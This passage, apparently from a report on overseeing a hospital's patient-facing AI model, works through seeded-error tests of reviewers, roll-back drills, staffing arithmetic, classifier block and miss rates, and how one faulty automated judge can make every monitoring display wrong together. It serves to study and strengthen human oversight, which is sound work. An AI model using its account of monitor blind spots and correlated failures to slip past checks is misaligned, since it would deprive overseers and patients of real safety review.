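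Sixty seeds are enough to reveal a serious problem but not a gradual decline. If reviewers caught 27 of 30 early in their shifts and 21 of 30 late in their shifts, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with the usual 80% power would take about 290 seeds in each period, or nearly five months at two a day.

The seeds belong among the flagged cases, where almost half are real failures anyway. Harmful replies are very rare in the random sample of unflagged replies, so adding one seed a day there could make staff far more alert than usual.

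**Roll-back drills.** Suppose five drills take 8, 12, 15, 25 and 70 minutes from the alarm to the order. The slowest time matters more than the median of 15 minutes. With a fault like version 45's, a 70-minute delay would allow about 24 extra harmful replies at full release, compared with five for a 15-minute delay. If conditions stay the same, there is a one-in-six chance that the next drill will be slower than all five. Some drills should take place at night. Some should be false alarms, because otherwise staff will learn to roll back without looking at the evidence.

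**Missing displays.** If operators do equally well without a display, they may not need it. But with 30 cases on each side, the test can reliably detect only drops of about 33 percentage points or more. A year of quarterly tests lowers that threshold to about 16 points. Removing a display, such as the assistant's explanation on an incident card, may sometimes improve decisions.

**Overrides and review time.** Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a high approval rate can mean either a strong model or a ceremonial review. The seeded errors can help tell these apart:

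| | Reviewers catch as many seeds as before | Reviewers catch fewer seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate steady | No sign of change | Reviewers may be objecting to the wrong cases |
| Override rate falling | The software has probably improved | Reviewers are probably deferring to it |

A drop in review time from six minutes to three could mean that the case display has improved or that operators are skimming. Skimming is more likely if operators spend no longer on complex cases than on simple ones.

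All these measures also monitor employees, and staff who know that their manager watches review time can leave a case open for longer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge both problems. The hospital should use the results to schedule breaks and training, not to rank people. If six reviewers shared the 60 seeds equally, someone who caught eight out of ten would have an interval from 49% to 94%, which is far too wide for a fair appraisal.

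### Dividing 720 minutes

Leaving aside the dose-change drafts, 90 flagged cases and 30 random ones take exactly 720 minutes at 6 minutes each. Spending 90 minutes approving a batch displaces 15 of them. Dropping 15 flagged cases would leave about seven harmful replies unread, while dropping 15 random ones would almost never leave any. It makes sense to drop the random cases that day, but doing so every day would remove the hospital's only check on replies that nobody flagged.

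The full workload is larger. The table adds up the staff work described in the previous sections, assuming that no case appears in two rows.

| Work | Minutes needed a day | A plan that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dose-change drafts | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged cases | 540 (90 cases) | 360 (60 cases) |
| Random unflagged replies | 180 (30 replies) | 48 (8 replies) |
| Release approvals | 16 | 16 |
| Rereading dismissed flags | 30 | 18 |
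| Labelling cases to check the automated judge | 13 | 13 |
| Testing the operators | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,039** | **715** |

The workload exceeds the available time by 319 minutes, a little over five hours. The plan in the last column fits the available time but leaves 30 flagged cases unread every day. About 13 of those would be harmful if staff chose which ones to skip at random, and fewer if the ranking worked well. One more full-time reviewer would cover the shortfall, and for a service that sends 50,000 replies a day, adding one is probably better than rearranging the existing hours.

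Without another reviewer, the hospital could read all 90 flagged cases in the same 360 minutes by spending four minutes on each instead of six. If the 30 extra cases were as likely to be harmful as the rest, reviewers would catch more failures overall as long as they caught more than 53% of the failures in the cases they read, compared with 80% at six minutes. The extra cases come from the bottom of the ranking, so the required rate is higher than 53%. Seeding errors at both speeds would show whether reviewers reach it.

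### How one setting disturbs another

Settings that improve the results on one display can worsen those on another. If the hospital retired strategy A, gave its 40 hours to B, and B kept finding failure families at the same rate, the loop would find 47 a month instead of 35, and the strategy display would show an improvement of about a third. But if only A tests whether the assistant recognises emergencies described in everyday language, the hospital would lose tests of that norm in four situations. Coverage of the norm-by-situation grid would fall from 80% to 76%, while coverage weighted by traffic would stay at 65%.

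The effect could later reach the review queue. A new model version resets the count of clean checks that keeps audit coverage uncertainty low. Without A, the loop might be slow to rebuild that count for symptom messages in everyday language, so the system would hold them all. At 200 such messages a day, checking the drafts would take 1,200 minutes a day. An operator who saw the overloaded queue would have little reason to connect it with a decision about testing hours made months earlier. A journal of setting changes, shown on the same timeline as the queue, would make the link easier to find.

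Lowering a threshold can also reduce the number of harmful cases that staff see. Suppose a stricter setting raises the number of cases sent to staff from 90 to 180, but the number of harmful ones only from about 40 to 43. If staff can read 120 cases and the ranking doesn't help, they will see about 29 harmful ones, over a quarter fewer than before. The stricter setting helps only if the ranking puts harmful cases near the top or if the system keeps holding unread drafts, which makes patients wait.

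Anthropic measured a similar trade-off in auto mode. A cautious first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding a second stage, which re-examined only what the first had blocked, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. If the same rates of wrongful blocking applied to 50,000 harmless replies a day, the first stage alone would hold 4,250 replies, which would take about 35 days of staff time to check. With both stages, 200 replies would be held, which would take about 1.7 days.

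### One faulty judge behind every display

The hospital's displays look like separate sources of evidence, but many of their figures may come from the same automated judge. Suppose the judge wrongly clears replies that ignore kidney disease:

- The strategy display shows no breaches of that kind, so operators move testing hours elsewhere.
- The coverage display fills with clean tests.
- Audit coverage uncertainty falls, so the system stops escalating such replies.
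- The tests in the approval record pass.
- The canary shows no rise in harm, and nothing triggers a roll-back.

All the displays agree, but this is weaker confirmation than an operator might think if the displays all depend on one judge. If that judge is wrong 10% of the time, they will all be wrong together one time in ten. Five displays that were each wrong 10% of the time for unrelated reasons would all be wrong together only once in 100,000 times.

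Adding a second AI model may not help much, since it can share the first one's blind spots. Zhu and Cai note that a critic shown the same misleading context as the agent isn't an external verifier, so a second model should use different evidence.

Displays should also show which judge produced each figure, so that operators can tell whether two figures are independent. The hospital can give the judge seeded errors too, and hundreds of these a day would take almost no staff time. People have to choose and label the errors, because a set selected using the judge's past verdicts would leave out the failures that the judge can't recognise.

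Complaints don't depend on the judge, so if more patients complain about advice on painkillers while every display stays green, the hospital should suspect that the displays are wrong.

### Detail, summaries and friction

A detailed display lets an operator check the evidence but takes longer to read. A summary saves time but may omit an important fact, and if a model writes it, it can also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests comparing summaries of an agent's work with the raw logs to find these omissions and errors.

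The better display depends on the task. Langer and colleagues describe one seminar group that considered a person who remotely oversees a fleet of self-driving cars and has to switch suddenly from other work. The group wanted the display to show the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and a short list of possible actions. A hospital operator who receives a roll-back alarm needs a similar display showing the affected version, how much harm has risen and the ways to undo the change. Someone approving a batch has more time to read the detail in the approval record. The seminar report proposes studies to compare interfaces but doesn't give results, so the hospital would have to test both displays with its own staff.

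Friction means deliberately making a person stop and think, for instance by having them record a verdict before they see the software's recommendation. It can counter automation bias, but it takes time. Adding a minute to each of the 40 dose-change drafts would take 40 minutes a day, enough time for nearly seven other checks. Adding a minute to all 120 daily checks would take enough time for 20.

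People may also resist friction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and the Claude Code figures show how many people bypass requests they find tiresome. The hospital should therefore save friction for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as approving a dose change, loosening a threshold or releasing a batch that affects severe norms.

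Roll-backs should be as easy as possible. Wrongly withdrawing a version for an hour removes some good fixes for that hour, but if the operator hesitated for an hour over version 45, about 21 more patients would receive a harmful reply. The operator can give the order first and write the explanation afterwards.
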